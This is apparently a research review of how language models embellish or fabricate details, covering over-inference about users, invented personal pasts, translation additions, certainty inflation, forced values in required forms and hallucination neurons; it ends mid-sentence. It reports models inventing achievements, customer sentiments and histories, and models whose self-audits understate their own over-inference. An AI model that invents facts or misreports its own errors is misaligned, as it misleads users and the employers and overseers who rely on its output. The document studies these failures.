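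Twelve models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, carried out six tasks for every user. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.7, split each response into claims about the user and sorted them into four classes. *Grounded* claims restate one of the facts, and *reasonable* claims make one common-sense inference from them. *Stereotype* claims are based on a group the user belongs to, such as software engineers, and *fabricated* claims have no basis. The *over-inference rate* is the share of claims in the last two classes.

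The share of claims without adequate support ranged from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B, with an average of 41.6%. The judge extracted 143,616 claims, or about 13 per response, so a typical response contained five or six such claims.

| Request | Stereotype | Fabricated | Over-inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe what you think my home looks like | 19.8% | 38.0% | 57.8% |
| Write me a letter of recommendation | 7.8% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
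| What do you think stresses me most? | 9.1% | 30.7% | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend in a city I don't know | 10.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| Write my dating profile | 4.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Choose me a $100 birthday gift | 8.8% | 18.3% | 27.0% |

The paper's abstract gives the top of this range as 59%, but the detailed results show 57.8%. A human annotator labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the two agreed 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference. This shows that the judge applied the rule much as a person would, but not that the rule is the right one.

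Some of these requests ask for invention. A job, a hobby and a cat are not enough to describe an apartment, so a user who asks what the model *thinks* the apartment looks like has asked for a guess. The prompt also told the models to be specific and personalised. Sun and colleagues anticipated this problem and instructed the judge to count an unsupported claim even when the task seemed to require it. They argue that a deployed system has no special access to what the user intended, but they accept that the rates for such tasks are upper limits. Some of the counted claims are hardly errors. If a user asks for a weekend itinerary, the claim that they are planning a weekend trip counts as over-inference, although the request implies it.

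The 57.8% for homes is therefore a poor measure of embellishment. The 27% of claims that went beyond the evidence for gifts is more informative, because a model can choose a gift without inventing anything about the user. For example, it can suggest a chalk bag because the user mentioned climbing.

Letters of recommendation fall in between. The user asked for a convincing letter but supplied no achievements, so models wrote that the user had "demonstrated exceptional leadership" or "mentored junior colleagues". The user may realise the model made this up, but an employer who receives the letter will not.

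Models also invented less about people who don't fit common stereotypes. A third of the users were deliberately unusual, such as a male kindergarten teacher who knits and deadlifts 500 pounds. Over-inference was 37.0% for this group and 44.8% for users who matched stereotypes, and it was lower for the unusual users in all 12 models. Most of the gap came from fewer stereotype claims, as one would expect if models fill in typical details and add less when those details don't fit.

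### Asking the model to check itself

After each response, the same model listed its own claims about the user and sorted them into the same four classes. Some models were much more lenient than others. Qwen3-8B labelled 13.0% of its claims as over-inference, while the outside judge's figure was 48.7%. Kimi K2.5 labelled 58.2% of its claims as over-inference, compared with the judge's 43.1%. For Gemini 3 Flash, both figures were 41.1%.

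Across the 12 models, those that reported the least over-inference tended to have the most according to the judge. The rank correlation was −0.60, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orderings. But with so few models, the 95% interval ran from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no relationship. The two counts also cover different sets of claims. GPT-5.5 split each of its responses into about 34 claims, whereas the judge found 12. A low self-reported rate is therefore no reason to prefer one model over another.

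Self-audits were more useful for comparing responses from the same model. When one response came from the half of a model's output that the judge rated worse and the other came from the better half, the model's self-audits agreed with the judge about which was worse between 58% of the time (Qwen3-8B) and 83% of the time (Qwen3.6-plus). Guessing would give 50%. Most of the models could distinguish supported from unsupported claims to some extent, but they applied very different thresholds for calling a claim unsupported.

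Sun and colleagues also asked the models to list what they could infer from the three facts and explain each inference. The judge found fault with only 0.7% to 4.6% of these claims. This fits the idea that a model has information about what the evidence supports but does not use it while writing. But the second request also drew attention to the evidence and removed any need to fill a letter or furnish an apartment, and either change could have lowered the rate.

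### When a guess goes into memory

In a small pilot with two of the imaginary users, Sun and colleagues had each model keep notes over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's notes grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round to 125 after the eighth, while GPT-5.4 nano's stayed at about 15. The prompt told the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, so the growth alone proves little.

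The researchers found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because of a later contradiction, although the prompt allowed it. In the second round, GPT-5.5 recorded that one user had an "urban professional lifestyle" and kept the note after the user described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun".

Stored guesses also make embellishment harder to measure. In the next conversation, the notes are part of the supplied material, so they support a claim about the user's urban lifestyle. A checker could catch the embellishment only by going back to what the user originally wrote.

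### Inventing a past

A model can also invent details about itself. Chen (2026), in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, tested one unnamed reasoning model in conversations where a user described a personal experience and asked for a reply in kind. In about 40% of turns, the model invented a personal history, including pets, a working-class childhood and a recent breakup. Readers can tell these details are false without a source document, because language models don't have personal histories.

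Chen's first attempt to measure this found almost no cases. Users in those conversations sought support from the model but didn't invite it to talk about itself. The rate rose only when the conversation reached a point where a human friend would usually share a similar story.

With a plain assistant prompt, the model still invented a past in 22% of turns, so the prompt in the main experiment contributed to the behaviour but wasn't its only cause. An instruction that ruled out a personal past cut the rate from 39% to 1%, while an unrelated extra rule had no such effect. The model could have answered sympathetically without inventing a story, and in most turns it did, though a user who asks for a reply in kind has arguably asked for an invented one. The result comes from one model and from material that Chen chose to elicit this behaviour, so it doesn't show how often chatbots do this in ordinary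 use.

### Small additions in translation

A translator has even less freedom to add content than someone rewriting a text. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026) describe additions of a word or two they found while working at Language Weaver, a machine translation company. In one example, the English was a warning about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program", and the model's Dutch translation named North Korea. The guess may have been right, but the English sentence doesn't identify a country, and a wrong guess in a diplomatic text could cause real trouble.

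Most of their examples are less dramatic. In Italian translations, models turned a view of the sea into a "breathtaking" view, described a large colour screen as "large and bright", and added "please" to a curt request. Readers would not notice these additions in a holiday listing, an advertisement or a polite message.

Vasileva and Sim found 22 such additions in 197 Italian translations, or 11%. Models from 2023 produced the translations, and the set includes only those that professional translators had commented on, so this isn't the rate for translation in general.

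Some additions are part of good translation. One model expanded "NSW" to "New South Wales" for Italian readers and replaced "A&E", the British term for a hospital emergency department, with the ordinary Italian term. Human translators do this deliberately and call it *explicitation*. Another model turned "Al's was around the corner" into "Al's shop was around the corner". Vasileva and Sim count this as correct, but "Al's" could also be a bar or a friend's house, so the translation is right only if the surrounding text shows that it is a shop.

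They also tried to find additions automatically, by matching words in the translation to words in the original and flagging any run of two or more unmatched words. This caught 17 of the 22 additions; the other five were single words. It also flagged 59 translations that the translators had not marked. Only three were strictly explicitations, and many of the rest came from faulty matching or freer phrasing.

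### From "may" to "is"

Illingworth writes that newer models have almost stopped giving him references that don't exist. He now sees overclaiming, where the source is real but the summary claims more than the source does, for example by reporting a correlation as a cause. This isn't strictly an embellishment, just as dropping the "may" from "may have had a minor heart attack" isn't, but it happens in the same tasks.

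In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), Belem, Wu and colleagues measured how often rewriting changes the certainty of a claim. In one of their examples, a radiology report gave lung disease as one possible explanation for what the X-ray showed, but the paraphrase presented it as the explanation. Five models paraphrased 397 single-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. They also rewrote the findings as *The New York Times* might report them, and the radiology sentences in simple language for patients.

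A judge model then compared each pair of texts without knowing which was the original and decided which sounded more certain. The table shows how often it found a difference in either direction.

| Model | Finding, paraphrased | Finding, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
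| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

People often disagree about certainty. When 129 people judged 240 of the pairs, their chance-corrected agreement was only about 0.25. The judge model's judgments matched the average human opinion more closely than a typical individual's did, so the model is a reasonable substitute for a person, but the percentages are approximate.

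Most of the models strengthened claims more often than they weakened them, usually by a factor of 1.5 to 2. But Llama 3.3 weakened radiology sentences more often than it strengthened them. When the larger GPT-5.4 rewrote findings as news, it changed the certainty of 46.1% of them but strengthened only 15.1%, so it must have weakened about 31%.

The larger Claude Opus 4.7 changed 55.7% of the news rewrites, compared with 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but it did hardly any better than Haiku on radiology. When Haiku repeatedly paraphrased its own radiology output, the share of sentences that sounded more certain than the original rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. Most of the change in scientific findings happened in the first round.

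Belem and colleagues also tested whether models strengthen claims they already believe, but found no meaningful relationship between a model's view of a finding and how it changed the finding's stated certainty. They think it more likely that models learn the conventions of each kind of writing, such as the confident "Researchers have discovered" of science journalism, or that later training rewards decisive answers.

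### Details that the genre usually contains

In all these tasks, the models added details that such texts usually contain. Case descriptions usually give an age and a blood pressure, letters of recommendation praise leadership, and holiday listings mention breathtaking views. People also expect an answer to cover every part of a question and a form to have no blanks, so the same pattern fits the partly covered questions in Mohammadi's pilot, where two models filled most of the gaps by default, and the required form fields that Usman tested.

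The best evidence for a link with genre comes from individual studies in which researchers changed the kind of text and the rate changed too. Claude Haiku 4.5 altered the certainty of 48% of findings when asked for a paraphrase and 75% when asked for a news story. Chen's model began inventing a past when the conversation called for a shared experience. The share of fabricated claims was more than twice as high in letters of recommendation as in gift suggestions, although the models had the same three facts about each user.

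Models can also alter the certainty of findings more often than journalists do. Belem and colleagues applied the same judge to the news stories journalists had written about the findings, and it flagged altered certainty in 23.9% of them, compared with 44% to 75% of the models' versions. The journalists had other goals and more context, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the models were doing more than reproducing average science journalism.

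An added detail is also easy to call "typical of the genre" after the fact. Models are built to produce likely text, so almost any fluent addition will be typical of some genre. For instance, a percentage is typical of research abstracts in general, but not of a qualitative study of poems. A stricter test would remove the same fact from two kinds of document, one that normally states it and one that doesn't, and predict in advance which kind the model will add it back to.

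## Can the format of a request force a model to invent details?

A case description usually gives the patient's age. A model can leave it out when writing prose, but a form can require it. Many companies have models fill in forms instead of writing prose so that other software can read the answers. Developers describe the form in a *schema*, which lists the fields, marks some as required, and can restrict a field to a fixed list of values, such as "positive", "negative" and "mixed".

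The software that runs the model can enforce a schema by blocking every token that would break it. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide says the model won't omit a required field or choose a value that isn't on the list, but the values it does provide can still be false. Google Cloud's *Structured output* documentation says that making a field required will "force the model to provide a value", and that when the prompt contains too little information, the model answers mainly from its training data.

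A value invented for such a field is a forced fabrication, a borderline case of embellishment. The format required the model to enter something, whereas nothing required it to mention B.B. King's 15 Grammys. But the developer didn't ask for an invention, and probably assumed that the material would always contain an answer. Anyone who later reads the database will see an ordinary entry and have no reason to doubt it.

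### One question in three formats

Usman's PhantomFill benchmark tests 13 models on questions that have no answer in the supplied material. In the main test, the model sees one of 40 invented social media posts along with its statistics, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the replies themselves. It then has to describe how people are reacting.

Usman asked for this description in three formats. The first was prose. The second was a form that let the model enter "insufficient evidence" or leave a field empty. The third was a form that allowed neither. It required the model to choose a sentiment from a closed list, name a minimum number of themes and give a representative reaction.

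A program scored the forms and counted any specific answer about the missing replies as an invention. A judge model scored the prose. The *coerced fabrication rate* is Usman's term for the share of required forms with invented values. The *escape utilization rate* is the share of answers without an invention when the form offers an honest option.

| Model | Prose | Form with "insufficient evidence" | Form with required fields |
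|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Six other open models | 92–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

Each figure for a single model comes from 40 trials, or 53 for Opus's two forms. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction once in 40 prose answers, never when the form had an honest option, and every time the form lacked one. The posts were the same throughout, so the format must have made the difference.

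Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination. The evidence is convincing for GPT-5.5 but weaker for most other models. Six of the nine open models invented reactions in at least 92% of their prose answers, so a form could hardly increase that rate. Sonnet invented reactions slightly less often in the forms than in prose, and Haiku refused to fill in the required form.

The scoring is also strict about sentiment. A post with 12,400 likes evidently pleased some people, so "positive" has some basis, even if it goes further than the evidence allows. GPT-5.5 had less basis for listing three themes from replies it never saw.

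### Closed lists and free text

In a second test, Usman gave models 20 customer support tickets that recorded details such as priority and the number of earlier contacts, but included no transcript of the customer's call. GPT-5.5 again invented nothing when it wrote in prose or had an honest option. In the required form, it invented the customer's sentiment in all 20 trials, complaints in three, and quotations in none.

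The difference comes from what each field accepts. In a text field, GPT-5.5 could write "no quote available". The closed list of sentiments had no such option, so every valid choice was a claim about a customer the model knew almost nothing about. It chose "frustrated" for a high-priority ticket with three earlier contacts. That is a reasonable guess, but in a database it looks like an observation. According to the paper's abstract, GPT-5.5 "quotes customers it never heard", but the ticket results contradict this.

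### Is this only obedience?

If a form doesn't let a model say that the evidence is insufficient, the model's answer may show only that it follows instructions. A witness who isn't allowed to say "I don't know" also has to name something, and we would blame the interviewer for the answer. This objection is largely right for GPT-5.5. It chose "insufficient evidence" every time the form offered it, so its 100% rate without that option mostly reflects a badly designed form.

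The format didn't force Sonnet or the open models to invent answers, since they had an honest option and still invented answers in 60% to 100% of trials. Most of them also did so in prose, so the form wasn't the main cause. A required form shows whether a model will invent an answer when it has to, while an optional form shows whether it will do so when it doesn't have to.

Usman also ran five open models with software that blocked any answer outside the schema but allowed an honest value in every field. In about 200 trials, no model used the honest value for the sentiment, the themes or the quoted reaction. Two models used it 12 times in total for a less important field that asked how controversial the post was. Usman argues that the models could produce the honest value but avoided it wherever it would have meant not giving an answer.

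Twelve cases are weak evidence for this interpretation, and nine of them came from Qwen2.5 7B. Three of the five models never used the honest value in any field. A simpler explanation is that all five already invented reactions in 82% to 100% of their prose answers, and adding an option to the form did not change that.

In a smaller test with ten trials per model, telling Phi-4 not to infer sentiment cut its inventions in the required form from 100% to zero, and it left every field empty. The same instruction had no effect on GPT-5.5 or three other open models, although a grounding instruction had almost eliminated gap-filling in Mohammadi's pilot. Adding a required form to a carefully worded prompt may therefore undo the benefit of the wording.

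### Differences between the Claude models

Size doesn't explain how the Claude models behaved. On the social media posts, Haiku 4.5, the smallest, refused the required form in all 40 trials and explained why in prose. Sonnet 4.6 invented answers in 90% of trials. Opus 4.8, the largest, refused in 39 of 53 trials and invented answers in 13%.

None of the three models invented anything about the support tickets. Haiku and Sonnet refused to fill in any of the required forms, while Opus returned a short form of its own with the status "insufficient data". When the ticket included a transcript, all three filled in every field correctly, so they weren't refusing all such forms.

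Usman suggests that training may discourage attributing invented words to one person more than it discourages describing the mood of a crowd. Alternatively, asking for a customer's exact words may have made the missing transcript more obvious. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it shows that a model's record on one kind of form doesn't reliably predict how it will handle another.

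A refusal written in prose is honest, but a program that requires a valid form will treat it as an error. On the social media posts, only GPT-5.5 with the "insufficient evidence" option avoided both inventing details and returning invalid forms.

A single researcher, Usman, created PhantomFill and generated all its inputs from templates. Usman also accessed the GPT and Claude models through coding tools that may add hidden instructions. The benchmark tests what models do when the evidence is completely missing, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens in real use.

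### Lists that must reach a certain length

A real document may contain some of the items a form requires, but not enough. Barali and Paudel (2026) tested this in *Padding to k* with eight open models and 558 documents, including emails, receipts and job adverts. They asked the models for every item of a certain kind, such as the requests in an email, and used a schema that could require at least three or five items.

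When a document had fewer items than the minimum, just showing the model the minimum raised the share of lists that were too long from 34.5% to 55.4%. One email contained a single request, but the schema required at least three. Qwen3.5-9B listed the request, a sentence that asked for nothing, and "Thanks, Alan".

Most of the extra entries were real text from the document with the wrong label, such as "Thanks, Alan". A program classed about 63% of the extra entries this way and about 30% as invented, though it was least reliable when it classed an entry as invented. Only the invented entries are strictly embellishments. The mislabelled ones are harder to catch because they pass a check that each entry appears in the document.

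Models padded their lists when the request called for more items than the document contained. Requiring a minimum number of items didn't lengthen lists when the document already had enough, and setting a maximum barely changed the share of lists that were too long. Telling models to list fewer items if necessary removed the effect on average, but they then missed more of the real items. When Qwen3.5-9B wrote out its reasoning, it mentioned the shortage in 88% to 89% of the outputs it padded, according to a phrase search.

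Public schemas rarely require a list to have two or more entries, but requiring just one can also lead a model to invent entries. When documents contained no relevant items, enforcing a minimum of one raised the share of lists with at least one entry from 35% to 82%.

A number in an ordinary prompt can have a similar effect. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Dekun Yang, 2026) describes a passage in which GPT-4o found one language error when given no target. When the prompt suggested there were six, it reported six, including two spaces before full stops.

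Some models invent values for fields they could leave empty. *SilentProbe* (2026) tested models on requests to online services, where each request had up to 20 fields but the task needed only three. Two models always filled in a field whose value they couldn't know, while five others never did so in 72 requests. These invented values are closer to ordinary embellishment than to forced fabrication, because the format didn't require them.

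### Asking for a longer answer

A requested length is less likely than a required field to make a model invent details, because the model can fill the space with general remarks, but it still affects accuracy. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words. The share of facts they could confirm fell from 94.5% in the shortest biographies to 90.5% in the longest. If the number of facts grew in proportion to the length, the longest biographies contained almost nine times as many unconfirmed facts as the shortest.

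One explanation is that a model uses the facts it knows best first and then runs out. Another is that each invention becomes part of the text the model uses to write the next sentence, which leads to more errors.

Zhao and colleagues favour the first explanation. They compared answers that spent 400 words on one part of a person's life with answers that spent 200 words on each of two parts, covering the same topics overall. The single-topic answers were 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points less accurate. Barali and Paudel describe a more extreme case from Ivgi and colleagues (2024), who asked models for 25 facts when at most ten existed. The models gave correct facts, then invented ones, then repeated themselves.

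To test the second explanation, Zhao and colleagues put an error in the first sentence of each biography and had GPT-4o continue. The rest of the biography was about as accurate as before (91.2% against 90.8%). But their printed example changes only Harrison Ford's date of birth, and a wrong birthday doesn't require further false claims to support it.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) argues that errors build on errors. In Alibaba's Qwen3 models, an unsupported claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one, and the ratio was higher in larger models. Where the ratio was 1.71, the chance of an unsupported claim rose from 29% after a supported claim to about 50% after an unsupported one.

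This pattern doesn't prove that one error causes the next, since a model with little information about someone's childhood may get several claims about it wrong for that same reason. Chakrabarti therefore intervened after the first invented detail, using a stronger model's probabilities to adjust the original model's token probabilities. This cut later unsupported claims by 35% to 74% across six models. The method keeps the average disagreement between the two models fixed, but the stronger model may still have contributed some of its own information.

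In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) report an experiment that helps to reconcile the two explanations. They took 111 answers containing a wrong fact and further claims based on it. When they replaced the first wrong fact with the correct one and had the model continue, the share of answers with later errors fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But replacing it with a different wrong fact reduced later errors by about as much. When asked directly, the models answered only 2 of the 111 questions correctly.

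The first error therefore usually came from missing knowledge, and what the model wrote there affected what followed. Some of the improvement may be due to the researchers choosing only answers where the model had built further claims on its wrong fact. Nearly all of these answers contained later errors, so almost any fresh start was likely to do better.

### Length when the facts are supplied

These studies asked models to recall facts and checked whether those facts were true. A model summarising a long report, by contrast, usually has more than enough material to fill the summary. If invented details still increase, running out of facts is a poor explanation.

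Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, found that long summaries tended to become less faithful towards the end. With source texts of about 8,000 tokens and summaries at most 30% as long, the average support score for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.76 in the first fifth of the summary to 0.61 in the last. Mistral 7B showed no consistent decline.

The scoring method may exaggerate the decline because it compares each claim with one piece of the source at a time. A closing sentence that draws several points together could score badly even if the source supports it. However, the scores of human-written summaries recovered towards the end under the same method.

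Shorter summaries also give a model fewer chances to make errors. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), limiting news summaries to 50 words reduced the share of judgments that found a summary inaccurate from 7.20% to 5.04%. The test with the limit included one fewer model, which could account for part of the difference.

Long answers may be less harmful when the model sets the length. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) compared 11 models in 30 languages and found that longer answers contained more hallucinated text, but not necessarily a higher proportion of it. The models wrote more in the languages they handled better, so they may have written at length where they had more information to give. A user who asks for 500 words about an obscure person sets the length regardless of how much information the model has.

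### What changes when the format changes

The replies were missing in all three of Usman's formats, but GPT-5.5 invented reactions in only one, so missing knowledge alone can't explain the inventions. Its prose answers show that it could detect the gap. This fits the hypothesis that a model can have information about what the material supports and still write unsupported details. The small open models are harder to interpret because they invented answers in every format. They may not have detected the gap, or they may have detected it and answered anyway. Phi-4, at least, could leave the fields empty when told not to guess.

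## What happens inside a model when it invents a detail?

A model's output looks the same whether the model fails to detect that information is missing or detects this and answers anyway. Researchers with access to the model's weights can look for a difference in the numbers it computes as it writes.

Much of this research is about wrong answers to questions, such as an invented birthplace for an unknown basketball player. Less of it is about unrequested details that a model adds to a summary, and the two may have different causes.

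### Attention, feed-forward layers and probes

A language model passes every token through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the *hidden state*, and each layer adds its output to these numbers. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state of the latest token into a probability for every possible next token.

Each layer has two parts. One part, *attention*, brings in information from earlier tokens. It consists of many *heads*, each of which gives every earlier token a weight, then adds up information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. Some heads mainly copy, so if one of them puts most of its weight on the word "Grammy" in an article, the model becomes more likely to write "Grammy" next.

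The other part, the *feed-forward layer*, processes each token's hidden state separately. It contains thousands of small units called *neurons*, each of which responds to certain patterns in the hidden state by adding its own numbers to it. Feed-forward layers seem to hold much of the knowledge a model gains in training.

In the B.B. King summary, attention can bring in "Grammy" from the article while the feed-forward layers supply the number 15. The division isn't strict, since attention heads also carry recalled facts from one token to another.

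A *probe* is a simple classifier that uses these internal numbers to predict something, such as whether the current token is an invention. A successful probe shows that the numbers contain this information, but not that the model uses it. Researchers test whether the model uses it by changing the numbers and checking whether the output changes.

Many of the results below are AUC scores. The AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen invention or error higher than a randomly chosen correct case, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect.

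### Recognising a name

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for signs that a model recognises a name. They asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and unknown if it got them all wrong.

They then analysed the hidden state at the end of each name with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a hidden state *x* as a sum of a few directions from a very large stock:

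$$x\approx b+\sum_j a_j d_j$$

Here *b* is a constant. Each direction *dⱼ* is called a *feature*, and *aⱼ* measures how active that feature is. For any one token, nearly all the features are inactive.

Some features were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. One was active for "Michael Jordan" and another for the misspelt "Michael Joordan". The same two features also distinguished the film *12 Angry Men* from the non-existent *20 Angry Men*, and known cities and songs from unknown ones.

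The researchers also changed the features' activity while asking the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names, some of which it normally declined to answer. Adding the "unknown" feature to the hidden state made it decline almost all of them, and altering the weights so that no layer could write in that feature's direction sharply reduced refusals. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one case it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously declined to discuss.

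Recognition also affects how much a model recalls. The attention heads that fetch facts about a name gave more weight to known names than to unknown ones, and adding the "unknown" feature reduced that weight even for known names. These interventions were strong, since the added numbers were about twice the size of the hidden state. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

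Researchers have traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. When a user asks a question, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and features for familiar names and subjects switch them off. The model therefore answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologises when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers turned on the features for familiar names, the model assigned Batkin a seemingly random sport.

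This mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the fact isn't. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. The features for familiar names were active, though less so than for Jordan, and they held back the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the familiar-name features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper. This is only part of the explanation, because turning on the features for unknown names did not make the model decline the question about Jordan.

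All these experiments used direct questions. A user who requests a summary isn't asking for any particular fact, so it is unclear whether the "can't answer" features play a role in summarizing. Even if they do, they would not have helped with the B.B. King summary, because King is a familiar name and the mechanism has no apparent way to detect whether the article mentions his 15 wins.

Ferrando and colleagues found another feature, in a small Gemma chat model, that seems more relevant. Its activity just before an answer distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 73%. In ordinary web text, it responds to statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". A model summarising the story of the sleeping ramp agent would need a similar signal for the reason he fell asleep. But in the feature's examples, the text states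 that information is missing, and an article that never mentions overtime contains no such statement.

### Neurons that accompany wrong answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that are more active when a model answers incorrectly. They asked six open models trivia questions, repeating each question ten times, and kept 1,000 that a model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly. GPT-4o marked the words that contained the answer, so that filler such as "The answer is" would not affect the comparison.

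For each of those words, they measured how much every neuron contributed to the output of its feed-forward layer:

$$\text{contribution of neuron } j=\frac{\lVert h^{(j)}\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

Here *h* is everything the layer adds to the hidden state, *h⁽ʲ⁾* is the part that comes from neuron *j*, and the bars stand for length. A classifier then learned to predict wrong answers from these contributions. Its training penalised large weights in a way that pushes most of them to zero, so it relied on fewer than one neuron in a thousand. Gao and colleagues call the neurons whose activity predicted a wrong answer *H-Neurons*, for "hallucination".

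The table shows how often the classifier was right. The figures in brackets are for classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | Trivia | Biomedical questions | Questions about made-up things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4% (61.7%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0% (61.1%) | 69.5% (52.8%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9% (62.0%) | 71.0% (56.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
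| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6% (65.2%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% (68.4%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

The last column covers questions such as who makes a medicine that does not exist. It is the closest of the three to embellishment, because there is no true answer and the model can only invent one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the chosen neurons did worse than random ones on these questions, although Gao and colleagues write that they did better in every model and test. For Mistral 7B, random neurons reached 81%, so most of its high score doesn't depend on which neurons were chosen.

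The researchers then multiplied the activity of the H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3 and ran four tests. They asked questions with false premises, such as that cats have feathers, and challenged the model's correct answers to see if it would abandon them. They also asked for harmful information, and supplied a document containing a false claim and asked a question about it. As the factor rose, models generally accepted more false premises, abandoned more correct answers, gave more harmful answers and followed the false document more often. The trend was uneven, and the smallest model's results on one test rose and then fell.

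Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote *over-compliance*, a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety. This would fit forced fabrication well, since a model that fills in a required field without evidence is complying too readily. It fits unrequested details less well, because a model can provide a requested summary without mentioning King's Grammys.

The test with the false document is even harder to apply to embellishment, because it counts following the document as a fault, while a user who wants a faithful summary wants the model to follow it. Turning up the "hallucination" neurons made models follow the document more closely on this test. The same neurons might therefore make a model more likely to fill a gap when asked, but less likely to replace the document's claims with its own knowledge.

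The neurons do not seem to come from assistant training. The classifiers also detected errors in the models as they were before that training, with an AUC of over 86% on trivia for the Mistral models, and the training changed these neurons less than most others.

### Do the neurons cause the errors?

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search with Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, MedGemma 4B. The researchers could still use the neurons they found to detect hallucinations. Their classifiers for Gemma, which used fewer than ten neurons each, reached an AUC of 81% on trivia and 97% on biomedical questions, but only 63% on questions people had typed into a search engine.

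Of the 22 neurons that the method selected for Gemma across three sets of questions, 19 had a close substitute, meaning an unselected neuron whose activity had a correlation above 0.7 with their own. When two neurons rise and fall together, a method that favours short lists keeps one more or less arbitrarily. Rerunning the selection on resampled questions also gave lists that only partly overlapped. A list of H-Neurons is therefore better understood as a sample from a larger group than as the place where errors arise.

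Cavus and colleagues also switched the neurons off, and Gemma's accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the fall could be the ordinary effect of damaging the model. The researchers interpret the rest as confirmation that the neurons have a causal role.

The direction of the change is surprising, because removing a cause of wrong answers should reduce their number. One possible explanation is that the scoring counted every refusal as wrong, so a model that refused more often would lose points on questions it would otherwise have guessed correctly. Alternatively, the neurons may help produce answers of all kinds. The published accuracy figures can't show which explanation is right.

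*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) found no significant effect in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, tested on 200 questions in each of six subjects. Switching off the neurons changed the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points, and tripling their activity had a similarly small effect. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the neurons indicate errors but don't control them, at least in such small numbers, and point out that Gao and colleagues measured compliance instead of accuracy.

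Their main result is that classifiers transferred poorly between subjects. Across five models, the average AUC was 78% on the subject a classifier was trained on and only 56% on other subjects. In one model, a classifier trained on code had an AUC of 21% on moral judgements, so reversing its verdicts would have worked well. Cavus and colleagues found much better transfer, with a classifier trained on trivia reaching 87% on biomedical questions.

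The tasks may explain the difference. Cavus and colleagues used only factual questions, while Vaddi and Vaddi included tasks such as judging whether a financial statement is positive, negative or neutral. With so few possible answers, a classifier might learn which answer the model tends to get wrong, which wouldn't help on other tasks. Many errors on such tasks are also misjudgements rather than inventions, although Vaddi and Vaddi call them all hallucinations.

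None of the three studies examined details that a model adds without being asked. If a classifier can fail when it is applied to financial statements instead of trivia, there is little reason to assume it would work on a summary.

### Copying from the article or recalling from training

The most direct internal evidence about embellishment comes from experiments in which the model had a text to work from. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, studied Llama 2 7B on the responses in *RAGTruth*. They defined two scores for each token the model writes:

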